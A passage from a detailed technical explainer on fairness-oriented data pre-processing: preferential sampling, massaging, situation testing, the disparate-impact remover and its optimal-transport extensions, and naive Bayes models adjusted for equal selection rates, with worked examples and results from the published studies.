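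Uniform sampling doesn't need a ranker. It draws ten people at random with replacement from each combination, so some people may be drawn more than once and others not at all. Each of the eight deprived people with positive labels has a 26% probability of not being drawn, even though the method is meant to enlarge their group. For someone in a combination of twelve, the probability is 42%.

Preferential sampling, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2010, replaces chance with the ranker's scores. The algorithm first computes the four reweighing weights and trains the ranker, then builds a new dataset from nothing:

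1. It adds as many full copies of the deprived group's positive records as the whole-number part of their weight, here one copy.
2. It multiplies the remainder of the weight by the size of the combination, here 0.25 × 8 = 2, and adds that many more copies, starting with the lowest scores.
3. It adds the ten lowest-scoring negative records of the deprived group, which leaves out the two nearest the line.
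4. It adds the ten highest-scoring positive records of the favoured group, again leaving out the two nearest the line.
5. It adds one full copy of the favoured group's negative records, plus the two with the highest scores.

Line 13 of the algorithm printed in the article contains a misprint. To find the remainder for the favoured group's negative records, it should subtract the whole-number part of their own weight, which is 1. Instead, it subtracts the whole-number part of the weight for the deprived group's negative records, which is 0 because that weight is 0.83. The remainder then comes out as 1.25 instead of 0.25, and the algorithm adds ten records to the original eight.

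Massaging and sampling both change the size of each combination of group and label by exactly M records, which in this example is 0.2 × 20 × 20 / 40 = 2. Massaging does this by changing four labels, and sampling does it by duplicating four records and dropping four others. Massaging relabels a borderline rejected woman as accepted, whereas preferential sampling drops her and duplicates a woman who was only just accepted.

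Preferential sampling avoids inventing outcomes, but it can have the same effect as massaging. Among the ten applicants, it drops the two people whom massaging would have relabelled and duplicates the woman at 76% and the man at 30%. In the resulting data, the labels again separate natives from non-natives perfectly.

The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Preferential Sampling* lists overfitting as a limitation of the technique. An overfitted model learns the peculiarities of its training records instead of general patterns, and duplicated records make this more likely. For example, many decision-tree algorithms do not create a rule for a single record, but two copies of one person's record can pass that check.

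Preferential sampling can require a lot of copying. In Census Income, high-earning women have a weight of 2.19, so each of them appears at least twice, and the ranker decides only which 336 of the roughly 1,770 appear a third time. Its choices matter more among low-earning women and high-earning men, because the algorithm drops 2,105 records from each group.

Removing records can also discard useful information, although this may be a minor problem in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested six ways of resampling training data in four public-policy settings. Adding and removing records gave similar results, so the smaller training sets did no appreciable harm, but the effect on disparities varied considerably across settings and strategies.

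### Twenty-five combinations

Kamiran and Calders compared five ways of preparing the data: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling with a naive Bayes ranker, and massaging with either a naive Bayes ranker or one based on the seven nearest neighbours. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours on each version, using the default settings of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit.

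The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They altered only the training parts, so the reported gap is the one the classifier produces on unaltered data.

They ran every experiment twice, once with S hidden from the classifier at prediction time, as their assumptions required, and once with S available, and the results were very similar. With S hidden, preferential sampling reduced the seven-neighbour model's gap on Census Income from 17.93 points to 0.11. With S available, it reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Always predicting a low income would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost a little under a fifth of its accuracy advantage over that rule.

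In Kamiran and Calders's experiments on Census Income, preferential sampling and massaging gave the best combinations of a small gap and high accuracy. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, though reweighing kept accuracy high. On Communities and Crime and on 60,420 records from the Dutch census, the methods also considerably reduced an initial gap of around 40 points, with little loss of accuracy. On Census Income, the methods were about as good as decision trees that the same group had designed to avoid discrimination, and better than modified naive Bayes models. Unlike those two approaches, they can be combined with any classifier.

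The correction to the training data carried over better to the predictions of some classifiers than others. Kamiran and Calders suspected that stability explained the difference. An unstable learner's predictions change a lot when a few training records change. Decision trees are unstable, while naive Bayes is stable because it uses averages over many people.

To test this, they massaged Census Income with a naive Bayes ranker and trained nearest-neighbour models on the result, with k, the number of neighbours, set to each odd number from 1 to 19. With k = 1, a changed label decides the prediction for every new person whose closest match is that record, whereas with k = 19 it is one of 19 votes. Both the gap and the accuracy increased with k, but the gap stayed below 4 points and accuracy varied by about two points. Kamiran and Calders concluded that an unstable learner is better if a small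 gap matters most, and a stable one if accuracy does.

The experiment isolates stability well, because only k changes. But the sensitivity that lets the correction affect the model also lets ordinary errors in the data affect it. This sensitivity is greater for label changes than for duplicates. Duplicating a record does not change the predictions of a model that uses only the nearest neighbour, since both copies have the same label.

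Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019) later found the same pattern in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, which adapted massaging and reweighing to data that arrive continuously. In this setting, a classifier that was once fair may become unfair. They processed records in chunks of 1,000. If the current classifier's predictions on a new chunk favoured one group, they corrected the chunk before using it to update the classifier.

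Iosifidis and colleagues replayed Census Income in chunks. Massaging cut the gap of a ten-nearest-neighbour model from 19 points to 4 and lowered its accuracy by almost one point. Reweighing could not help that model because it ignores weights. Naive Bayes still discriminated after either correction. Massaging did better than reweighing overall, which they attribute to massaging acting on selected individuals near the decision boundary while reweighing acts on whole groups. Classifiers that kept learning from old and new chunks generally did better than ones that started afresh whenever discrimination appeared.

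### Relabelling by situation testing

Massaging chooses people by their score and stops when the total gap is zero, regardless of whether any particular person suffered discrimination. In 2011 Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed a method that starts from that question.

Luong and colleagues based their method on situation testing, a way of gathering evidence of discrimination for legal cases. Investigators send two people who differ only in a protected attribute to apply for the same job or flat, and compare how each is treated. The algorithm imitates this with existing records. For a rejected woman, it finds the most similar women and the most similar men. If four of the five nearest men succeeded but only one of the five nearest women did, the difference is 60 percentage points, and the algorithm treats her rejection as discriminatory and corrects her label.

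Kamiran and Calders point out that Luong and colleagues' method is very close to massaging with a nearest-neighbour ranker. Massaging changes the fewest labels needed to close the overall gap, while Luong and colleagues continue until all the labels are consistent. Kamiran and Calders think Luong and colleagues' data are probably preferable legally, because they contain fewer "illegal inconsistencies". But they doubt whether a classifier trained on such data would be free of discrimination, and leave the question open.

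That doubt is reasonable, because an overall gap can arise even when no employer treats women worse than men. Suppose that education employers reject every applicant, and that women apply to them far more often than men do. Each rejected woman's nearest male neighbours are rejected too, so situation testing changes nothing and the gap stays. Massaging would instead promote women until the gap had gone.

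Which result is right depends on whether the choice of job is an acceptable explanation for the gap. Kamiran and Calders accept that some gaps have such explanations, as when a car insurer considers past accidents and therefore refuses more men than women. The Eindhoven group soon developed "local" versions of massaging and preferential sampling, which treat one feature as a legitimate explanation and remove only the part of the gap that it does not explain. If that feature were job type, the local version of massaging would promote none of the five women in the ten-applicant table, because women did no worse than men in the two kinds of job that both applied for.

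The weak point of situation testing is the choice of neighbours. Women and men with identical records may have had different opportunities to build them, so a woman's closest match on paper may be a less able man. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) address this with counterfactual situation testing, which uses a causal model to estimate what the decision would have been if the same person had belonged to the other group, allowing for the effect of group membership on the other features. The reliability of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

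### Later tests of preferential sampling

Few researchers use these methods now. The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* lists five publications that used preferential sampling. Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark for pre-processing methods includes reweighing but neither massaging nor preferential sampling.

Software libraries still offer these methods. Bantilan's library includes massaging and both kinds of sampling, and lets the user choose the ranker. Bantilan tested massaging on German Credit with sex, age and foreign-worker status as protected attributes. With logistic regression, massaging reduced the gap in all three cases, but least for sex, which had the smallest initial gap. The R package *fairmodels* (2021) takes a list of probabilities from the user instead of training a ranker. This makes it easier to address the objection about biased rankers, because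 the user can supply scores from a model that leaves out suspect features.

In the most recent test, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) applied reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling to five datasets, four about credit and one a version of Census Income with 32,561 people. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting on each. The table gives the range across the three models for Census Income. The last column is the share of high-earning women the model correctly identified, divided by the same share for men.

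| Training data | Selection-rate ratio | Ratio of true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.32–0.33 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Reweighing | 0.56–0.63 | 1.25–1.31 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.48–0.60 | 1.09–1.29 |
| Preferential sampling | 0.92–1.12 | 1.61–1.77 |

Only preferential sampling brought the selection-rate ratio above 0.8, and it did so with all three models. This agrees with the ranking Kamiran and Calders found, using classifiers that are still in common use. The last column shows a drawback of preferential sampling. Before any correction, the models recognised high-earning women and men almost equally often, but afterwards they recognised the women 1.6 to 1.8 times as often.

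Much of that shift follows from the difference in base rates. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the census data are high earners. A classifier that selects 20% of each group can include all of the high-earning women but at most two thirds of the high-earning men. Any method that equalises selection rates on these data while keeping the overall rate near its original level has the same limit.

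Preferential sampling can also overshoot. On a Taiwanese credit-card dataset, it moved logistic regression's ratio from 0.57 to 1.14, putting women, previously at a disadvantage, ahead of men. With the random forest, the ratio after sampling was 0.82. Reweighing gave 0.78 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the random forest. Cavus and Yardimci report no accuracy figures, so their study does not show how the larger corrections affected accuracy.

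Cavus and Yardimci were mainly interested in recourse, meaning what a rejected applicant would have to change to be accepted. They measured how much harder this was for the disadvantaged group by the number of features a person had to change, the overall size of the change, and how far past the cut-off the suggested changes carried them. On the last measure, the average disadvantage was 0.200 without any correction, 0.234 with reweighing, 0.270 with uniform sampling and 0.093 with preferential sampling. They conclude that preferential sampling is promising for recourse as well, but in significance tests they found no reliable difference between the methods on this measure (p = 0.58) or on the number of features (p = 0.71). The only significant difference was in the overall size of the change, where reweighing and uniform sampling both increased the disadvantage compared with no correction.

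## The disparate-impact remover

Reweighing, massaging and preferential sampling leave the features unchanged, so a classifier trained on the corrected data may still select the groups at different rates. Feldman and colleagues changed the features instead. If the features carry no information about a person's sex, a classifier that sees only those features must select men and women at the same rate, whatever labels it was trained on.

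"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" presents a test of whether a dataset's features reveal the protected attribute, and a repair that alters the features until they do not. Most later writers call the repair the disparate-impact remover.

Feldman and colleagues frame the test as an audit. Alice, an employer, selects people with a secret algorithm, and Bob, an auditor, sees only the data. If Bob cannot work out people's sex from the features, no algorithm that Alice runs on those features can treat the sexes differently, so she never has to disclose hers. They assume that Alice does not use the protected attribute itself as an input.

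### Testing whether the features reveal the group

Bob trains a model to guess each person's group from the features. He measures its balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess = favoured | deprived) + P(guess = deprived | favoured)]

A model that guesses the same group for everyone is always right about one group and always wrong about the other, so its balanced error rate (BER) is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In Census Income, 67% of people are men, so guessing "man" every time is 67% accurate.

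The link to the four-fifths rule takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the deprived group and a share r of the favoured group. Bob can turn it into a guess about group membership by calling everyone it selects "favoured" and everyone it rejects "deprived". His guess is wrong for a share β of the deprived group and a share 1 − r of the favoured group, so

BER = (β + 1 − r) / 2 = 1/2 − (r − β) / 2

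The BER is one half minus half the selection-rate gap. The classifier breaks the four-fifths rule when β / r is 0.8 or less, which means that r is at least 1.25β and the gap is at least β / 4. Therefore

BER ≤ 1/2 − β/8

For β = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4625. A classifier that selects 30% of women breaks the rule if it selects 37.5% of men or more, and a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a BER of 0.4625. If the best possible predictor of sex has a higher BER, no classifier that selects 30% of women can have disparate impact.

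Conversely, any predictor of group membership becomes a classifier if Alice selects everyone it guesses to be in the favoured group. If the predictor has a BER of ε and this classifier selects a share β of the deprived group, it selects a share β + 1 − 2ε of the favoured group. The deprived group's share is at most 0.8 times the favoured group's exactly when ε is at most 1/2 − β/8.

The data on the ten job applicants fail the test. The rule based on job type alone selects 40% of the women and 100% of the men, a gap of 60 points, so using it to predict sex gives a BER of 0.2, far below the threshold of 0.45.

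Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, restate the result in terms of the two groups' distributions. The lowest BER that any predictor can reach is

½ × (1 − d)

where d is the total variation distance between the groups. This is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall within any one region of feature values. A classifier amounts to a choice of region, so d is also the widest selection-rate gap that any classifier on these features can produce. If the lowest possible BER is 0.47, no classifier can have a gap of more than 6 points.

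To run the test, Bob trains a model to minimise BER, estimates β from the data and compares the model's BER with the threshold. If the BER is above the threshold, he certifies the data as free of disparate impact. One sentence in the paper's experimental section reverses this rule, but the proof and the algorithm clearly support the version given here. Minimising BER exactly is computationally intractable, so Feldman and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a margin as possible. They weight its errors so that both groups count equally.

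### Where the certificate fails

The threshold depends on β, the selection rate of a classifier that may not exist yet. Feldman and colleagues estimate β from the data and suggest using the lower end of the plausible range. But the certificate is supposed to cover every classifier, including ones that predict an outcome other than the recorded one, and a later user may be far more selective. The table shows how the verdict changes with β for a dataset whose lowest possible BER is 0.47.

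| Share of the deprived group selected (β) | BER threshold | Verdict | Lowest possible selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4375 | Certified | 50 / 56 = 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.4625 | Certified | 30 / 36 = 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.4875 | Not certified | 10 / 16 = 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.4975 | Not certified | 2 / 8 = 0.25 |

An auditor who certified these data based on a past hiring rate of 30% would mislead an employer who now hires 10% of applicants. Reporting the maximum gap of 6 points would be safer, since each user could then work out what it means at their own selection rate.

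As β approaches 0, the threshold approaches 0.5, which every dataset satisfies or nearly satisfies, so a finding of disparate impact implies almost nothing about predictability. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the deprived group without hiring them, which would lower β and make its discrimination harder to detect.

The test also depends on the quality of Bob's model. The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, and a real model may do worse. A low BER on fresh records is good evidence that the features reveal the group, but a weak model can have a high BER, and the data can pass, even when they do. Feldman and colleagues note that better learning algorithms make the test more sensitive, so the progress that lets a classifier pick up subtle biases also helps an auditor find them.

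They checked the test on German Credit, Census Income and the records of 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They made 21 versions of each dataset, the original and 20 with different degrees of repair, and trained three kinds of classifier on each version. No classifier on certified data had a selection-rate ratio far below 0.8. A few had ratios slightly below it, probably because of error in the estimate of β. Many classifiers on uncertified data had acceptable ratios, but at least one classifier on each uncertified dataset had a ratio close to or below 0.8.

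### Repairing a feature

If the data fail, Alice can ask for a repaired version. The repair keeps each person's rank within their own group and replaces the value attached to that rank. Let F(x) be the share of a person's group with a value of x or less, and let Q(u) be the value at rank u in a given group. For a person with value x the repair computes u = F(x), looks up Q(u) in every group and takes the median:

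repaired value = median over the groups of Q(u)

With two groups, the median is the midpoint. The paper's example uses invented test scores in which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive (750 + 500) / 2 = 625. Two standard deviations above the mean is nearly the 98th percentile, not the 95th as the paper's caption states. The 95th percentiles would be about 714 for women and 482 for men.

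After the repair, both groups have the same distribution, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and the score gives no information about sex. Everyone keeps their rank within their group. Feldman and colleagues leave the labels unchanged so that a classifier can still learn which scores are associated with success.

The idea resembles the Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. Feldman and colleagues note that an analyst could rank people within their school, which correlates with race, instead of within their racial group. The analyst would then not need data on anyone's race to do the repair.

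The disparate-impact remover uses the median of the groups' values at each rank because this changes the data least. The change is measured by the earthmover distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. For a single feature, this equals the average difference between two groups' values at the same rank. At each rank, the median has the smallest total distance to all the groups' values. If three groups had scores of 750, 500 and 480 at the same rank, everyone at that rank would receive 500.

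With only two groups, every point between the two values has the same total distance to them, so the midpoint is a convention. An analyst could equally leave the women's scores alone and raise the men's. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, prefer to change only the group that does worse, because they want to help that group without making the other do worse. They take an already trained classifier and look for the distribution of inputs that minimises its disparity.

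Copying the better-off group's feature distribution does not always work. In one of their examples, a classifier's false positive rates differed by 25.1 points between two groups. Giving the worse-off group the other group's distribution widened the difference to 43.6 points, because the features related to the outcome differently in the two groups. A distribution designed to remove the difference did so entirely.

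### Partial repair

A full repair can cost accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues let the analyst choose a repair level λ between 0 and 1. Their geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

The table applies it to the test scores, with the share of each sex that would pass a cut-off of 550.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
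|---|---|---|---|
| Woman two standard deviations above average | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Man two standard deviations above average | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Women who pass 550 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| Men who pass 550 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 16% |

Some features take only certain values, and a point between two of them may be meaningless. The combinatorial repair therefore moves people along the list of values that occur. If education has five levels, and the full repair would take someone from level 5 to level 3, then λ = 0.5 takes them to level 4. The drawback is that the repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that under this repair the data become steadily fairer as λ rises, but they do not prove it.

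Moving values halfway to their fully repaired positions does not bring the pass rates halfway to parity. At λ = 0.5 the men's rate is still only about a tenth of the women's. Del Barrio and colleagues construct a case where the geometric repair achieves almost nothing until λ is near 1. One group's values are spread evenly between 2 and 3, and the other's between −3 and −2. At λ = 0.8 the repaired ranges are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, which still do not overlap, so a cut-off at 0 selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. If the groups start further apart, the same holds for values of λ even closer to 1.

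They propose a random repair instead, in which each person receives the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original one. This limits the selection-rate gap of any classifier, on any data, to at most 1 − λ, or 20 percentage points at λ = 0.8. On Census Income, they measured how much repair each method needed for the selection-rate ratio of a logistic regression to meet the four-fifths standard. The random repair needed λ = 0.3 and had an error rate of 20.7%, while the geometric repair needed λ = 0.55 and had an error rate of 21.4%. For a random forest, both needed λ = 0.5, with error rates of 19.3% for the random repair and 20.8% for the geometric repair. The drawback of the random repair is that two applicants with the same sex and the same record can receive different scores.

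### Results on Census Income and German Credit

Feldman and colleagues measured the loss of utility from repair, defining utility as 1 − BER for predicting the label. A utility of 50% is no better than guessing. They removed every protected attribute from the features, repaired the rest in steps of 0.1 from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and trained classifiers that gave both label classes equal weight.

On Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered the utility of a support vector machine from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with people grouped by whether they were over 25, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, leaving the repaired data perfectly fair but useless for prediction. All the original datasets broke the four-fifths rule, and each met it at some level of repair. Some partly repaired versions overshot parity, with a ratio above 1. The geometric and combinatorial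 repairs performed about equally well.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that the contrast comes from the credit labels, and note that other fairness methods lose accuracy on the same data. The small sample may also have contributed. German Credit has 1,000 people, 19% of them 25 or younger (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025, *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*), which leaves fewer than 200 from whom to estimate the younger group's distribution of every feature.

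The 74% for Census Income is also lower than it might have been. The repair requires ordered values, so Feldman and colleagues discarded every feature with unordered categories, including occupation and marital status, which are good predictors of income. The two-point loss therefore reflects only the effect of repairing the remaining features, not of discarding the others.

They also repaired Census Income for race and sex together, treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race or sex alone. This is encouraging for analysts concerned with several protected attributes, but it may not hold for smaller datasets, because Census Income is so large that even the smallest of the four groups has many members.

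The repair gave higher accuracy at any given level of fairness than the published results for a fair naive Bayes model, a penalised logistic regression and learned fair representations. Part of that advantage came from the logistic regression used with the repair, which was already much fairer and more accurate on unrepaired data than the one in the earlier comparison, probably because it weighted the two classes equally.

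### Patterns across features

The guarantee of equal selection rates holds for a single repaired feature. Real datasets have many features, and Feldman and colleagues repair them one at a time. Each repaired feature on its own gives no information about group membership, but a combination of them may still reveal it.

Suppose two features, A and B, can each be 1 or −1, and they are always equal in women and always have opposite signs in men.

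| Group | A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other half of the women | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half of the men | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The other half of the men | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Half of each sex has A = 1, and half of each sex has B = 1. Each feature already has the same distribution in both sexes, so the repair changes nothing. But A equals B for every woman and no man, so a classifier that uses both features can still select exactly the women.

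The test can also fail to detect this. Because the pattern is symmetrical, a linear support vector machine does best by giving both features a weight of zero. It then predicts the same group for everyone, which gives a BER of 0.5, so the data pass the test even though a nearest-neighbour model would identify everyone's group correctly.

A year later, some of the same researchers used the repair to measure how much a trained model depends on an attribute through its proxies (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016, *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*). They ran the model on data from which they had removed the attribute's traces and recorded how far accuracy dropped. They acknowledged the problem, writing that because they work one feature at a time, they "cannot guarantee that all influence can be removed".

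It is harder to say how much this matters with realistic data. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) simulated 10,000 people in two groups of about equal size and used linear regression to predict an outcome from two features. One feature was a count that rose steeply with the other feature in one group but barely did in the other group. Repairing the features separately brought the two groups' predictions closer together, but the group with the linked features kept a much longer tail of high predictions, because the same people had high values on both features. Repairing the features jointly made the two distributions nearly identical.

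### Repairing features jointly

Johndrow and Lum repair the features one at a time. They repair the first as before, by rank within the group. For the second, they rank each person among members of the same group who have the same repaired value of the first feature. For the third, they rank each person among group members who match on the first two repaired features, and so on. By the rules of conditional probability, the repaired features are then jointly independent of the group, provided that the analyst has estimated each conditional distribution correctly.

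Johndrow and Lum's method also handles yes-or-no features, which the original repair cannot. The original repair uses a fixed rule that gives the same new value to everyone in a group who has the same old value, so it cannot change the value for only some of them. Johndrow and Lum break ties at random. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women have a driving licence, the groups are equally large, and the target for both is the overall rate of 60%. A third of the women without a licence, chosen at random, are then changed to "yes", and a quarter of the men with one are changed to "no".

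In the example with A and B, feature A stays unchanged. All women with A = 1 have B = 1, so they tie, and the chain replaces each one's B with a coin toss. This removes the pattern, along with any useful information in B. So that an individual's prediction doesn't depend on a single random draw, Johndrow and Lum create 50 repaired versions of the data and average the results.

They applied the chain to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with race as the protected attribute. The features were age, sex, number of prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges, and the model predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years. They argue for equal predictions across races because arrests reflect policing as well as crime, so nobody knows how much the recorded differences reflect real differences in crime.

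Without the repair, a random forest rated far more black defendants as high risk, even though race was not among its features. With the repair, the groups' distributions of predicted risk were almost the same. The area under the curve, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who was rearrested above one who was not, fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the share wrongly flagged as high risk fell from 24% to 18% for black defendants, but rose from 13% to 22% for white defendants and from 12% to 19% for Hispanic defendants.

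The chain requires a lot of work from the analyst. Johndrow and Lum fitted a separate statistical model for almost every feature, checked each model by hand and warned against automating the process. This is practical with six features but would not be with several hundred.

Del Barrio and colleagues approached repair through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another most efficiently. They showed that the midpoint repair of Feldman and colleagues is a special case. The midpoints form a Wasserstein barycentre, a distribution that minimises the average squared distance to the groups' own distributions. For a single feature, the value at each rank is a weighted average of the groups' values at that rank. If the weights are the group sizes, the larger group moves less. If women were a quarter of the test-takers in the earlier example, 750 and 500 would both become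 562.5 instead of 625.

The barycentre, unlike ranks, is also defined for many features at once. The algorithm pairs women with men to minimise the total squared distance between partners across all features, then moves both partners to the same point between them. In the example with A and B, it can pair women at (1, 1) with men at (1, −1), and women at (−1, −1) with men at (−1, 1). The midpoints are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both sexes, so sex can no longer be recovered and feature A is unchanged.

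When the groups differ in size, one person may need several partners. Del Barrio and colleagues tried two solutions. One moves each person to the average of their partners' points, which leaves the groups slightly different. The other splits each person into several weighted copies, one for every partner, which makes the groups identical. They trained classifiers on 27,325 census records with five numerical features and applied the repairs to 2,500 test records, with sex as the protected attribute.

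| Repair | Error, logistic regression | Selection-rate ratio | Error, random forest | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| One feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Jointly, one point per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Jointly, several copies per person | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The version with copies was the best on both measures, but the margins of error on the ratios are about 0.1 in each direction, so repairing one feature at a time did nearly as well at removing the gap. On these five features, joint patterns do not seem to have revealed much about the protected attribute. Using copies also creates a practical problem, because a lender needs one decision for each applicant and an applicant's copies can receive different ones. The experiment did not have to resolve this.

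Del Barrio and colleagues also justify the barycentre in terms of accuracy. They prove an upper limit on how much accuracy the best possible classifier can lose, assuming that a person's probability of the positive label changes gradually with the features. The limit grows with the distance that the repair moves people's features, and using the barycentre as the target makes the limit as small as possible. The actual loss may be much lower, though, and another target might do better on a given dataset.

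Transport can also repair unordered categories, such as occupation. For each category, Adler and colleagues set the target share to the median of the groups' shares. If 30% of men and 10% of women are managers, the target is 20% for both. The algorithm then changes the recorded occupations of as few people as possible to meet all the targets. It chooses arbitrarily among people with the same occupation, so a man recorded as a manager may appear in the training data as a clerk.

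### New applicants

A bank that trains on repaired features must repair every later applicant's features in the same way. For a single feature this is easy, since the bank can look up the applicant's rank in the stored distribution for their group. But the repair requires the applicant's protected attribute at the time of the decision, as do the separate cut-offs that Kamiran and Calders ruled out, and it can raise the same legal problems.

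Another problem with a joint repair is that it pairs only people already in the data, so a new applicant has no partner. Recomputing everything for each newcomer is slow, since the work grows with the cube of the number of records. De-Diego and colleagues instead extend the existing repair smoothly to the space between known people. The extension preserves a many-feature version of order, so it does not move newcomers past their neighbours.

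De-Diego and colleagues tested the method on German Credit with age as the protected attribute, repairing only loan size. The selection-rate ratio improved for at least one of the three classifiers, and accuracy hardly changed. Feldman and colleagues had repaired every ordered feature of the same dataset and lost all predictive power, so the choice of which features to repair may matter as much as the method. De-Diego and colleagues recommend making that choice with experts in the field and in sociology.

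Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) consider organisations that have large archives but few records of the protected attribute in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*. They design the repair on a small sample of people whose group is known, using an interpolated grid of feature values, and then apply it to the archive. The repair removes differences between racial groups only among people with the same level of education. Like the local versions of massaging, it leaves any gap that education explains, so overall selection rates can still differ. It also requires a group label for every archived record, so the analyst has to use the other data to estimate any missing labels.

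Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, do not use individual group labels and apply the same map to everyone. To compute the map, they need only the distribution of the features in each group of the wider population, for example from a census, and they assume that their data are an unbiased sample of that population. In their motivating example, a school changes its entrance exam, and applicants from poorer backgrounds have fewer resources to adapt. The school does not know which applicants these are, but it can adjust the scores so that the old cut-off admits both groups at the same rate.

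A group-blind repair solves the problem of missing data but gives up the within-group ranking that Feldman and colleagues took care to protect. A single map that keeps all scores distinct and in order cannot make two different distributions the same, so the repair must merge some scores, reorder them or assign them partly at random.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) warns that transport-based methods depend on how the analyst measures distance, can be sensitive to outliers, and may behave badly when groups are very unequal in size or when a group's values form several clusters. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares algorithms for computing the barycentre on fairness datasets. Algorithms that work directly on the recorded points tended to improve the selection-rate ratio but reduce accuracy, while those that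 train a neural network tended to keep accuracy but leave part of the gap in selection rates.

Many researchers now apply the same idea to a model's output instead of its inputs. *FairPOT* (2025) partially aligns the groups' risk scores, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) narrows the difference between the two groups' predictions at each rank while keeping their weighted average, much as the geometric repair does with a feature. A prediction is a single number, so once its distribution is the same in both groups, no combination of features can reveal the group through it.

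## Naive Bayes models and decision trees built for equal selection rates

The methods so far change the data, and the analyst can then train any classifier on the result. In 2010 Calders and his co-authors also tried to build equal selection rates into the classifier itself, adapting naive Bayes models and decision trees, two of the simplest classifiers in common use.

### Adjusting a naive Bayes model

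A naive Bayes model counts how common each outcome is, and how common each feature value is among people with that outcome. It multiplies these shares together as if the features were unrelated once the outcome is known, which is the "naive" part. Take the rejected native woman among the ten job applicants who has a high school diploma and applied for an education post. The factors below are, in order, the shares for outcome, sex, ethnicity, degree and job type:

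accept: 7/12 × 3/8 × 6/8 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 0.0101

reject: 5/12 × 4/6 × 2/6 × 2/7 × 4/7 = 0.0151

The model adds one to every count because no applicant for an education post was accepted, which would otherwise make the first product zero. Her score is 0.0101 / (0.0101 + 0.0151), or 40%, as in the earlier ranking.

*Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) proposed three ways of making a naive Bayes model select the groups equally. The simplest adjusts only the part of the calculation that involves S. An ordinary model multiplies P(Y) by P(S | Y), the share of each group among people with a given outcome. The adjusted model uses the equivalent product P(S) × P(Y | S), where P(Y | S) is each group's rate of positive outcomes. This form is easier to adjust because the women's acceptance rate can rise while the men's stays the same. In the ordinary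 form, the shares of men and women among accepted applicants must add up to one, so changing one changes the other.

The algorithm shifts these rates a little at a time:

1. Classify the training records with the current model and measure the selection-rate gap. Stop if it is zero or negative.
2. If the model gives fewer positive predictions than there are positive labels in the data, raise the deprived group's count of positive records by 1% of the favoured group's negative count. Lower the deprived group's negative count by the same amount.
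3. Otherwise, raise the favoured group's negative count by 1% of the deprived group's positive count, and lower its positive count by the same amount.
4. Recompute P(Y | S) from the new counts and go back to step 1.

The method changes only the counts behind P(Y | S), and the choice between steps 2 and 3 keeps the total number of positive predictions near the number in the records. Allgood, Ehrlich and colleagues implemented it with the 1% step size in *That's Not Fair*, a student project at Carleton College. They found that a smaller step size brings the gap closer to zero but takes longer.

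For the ten applicants, the unadjusted model accepts four men and two women. That equals the number of positive labels, so the loop starts with step 3 and lowers the men's acceptance rate from 80%. After 65 rounds the rate is 54%, and the man who scored 69% is rejected. The model now accepts only five people, so the loop switches to step 2 and raises the women's rate from 40%. After 31 more rounds that rate is also about 54%, and the woman who scored 40% is accepted. The model now accepts three men and three women, and the loop stops.

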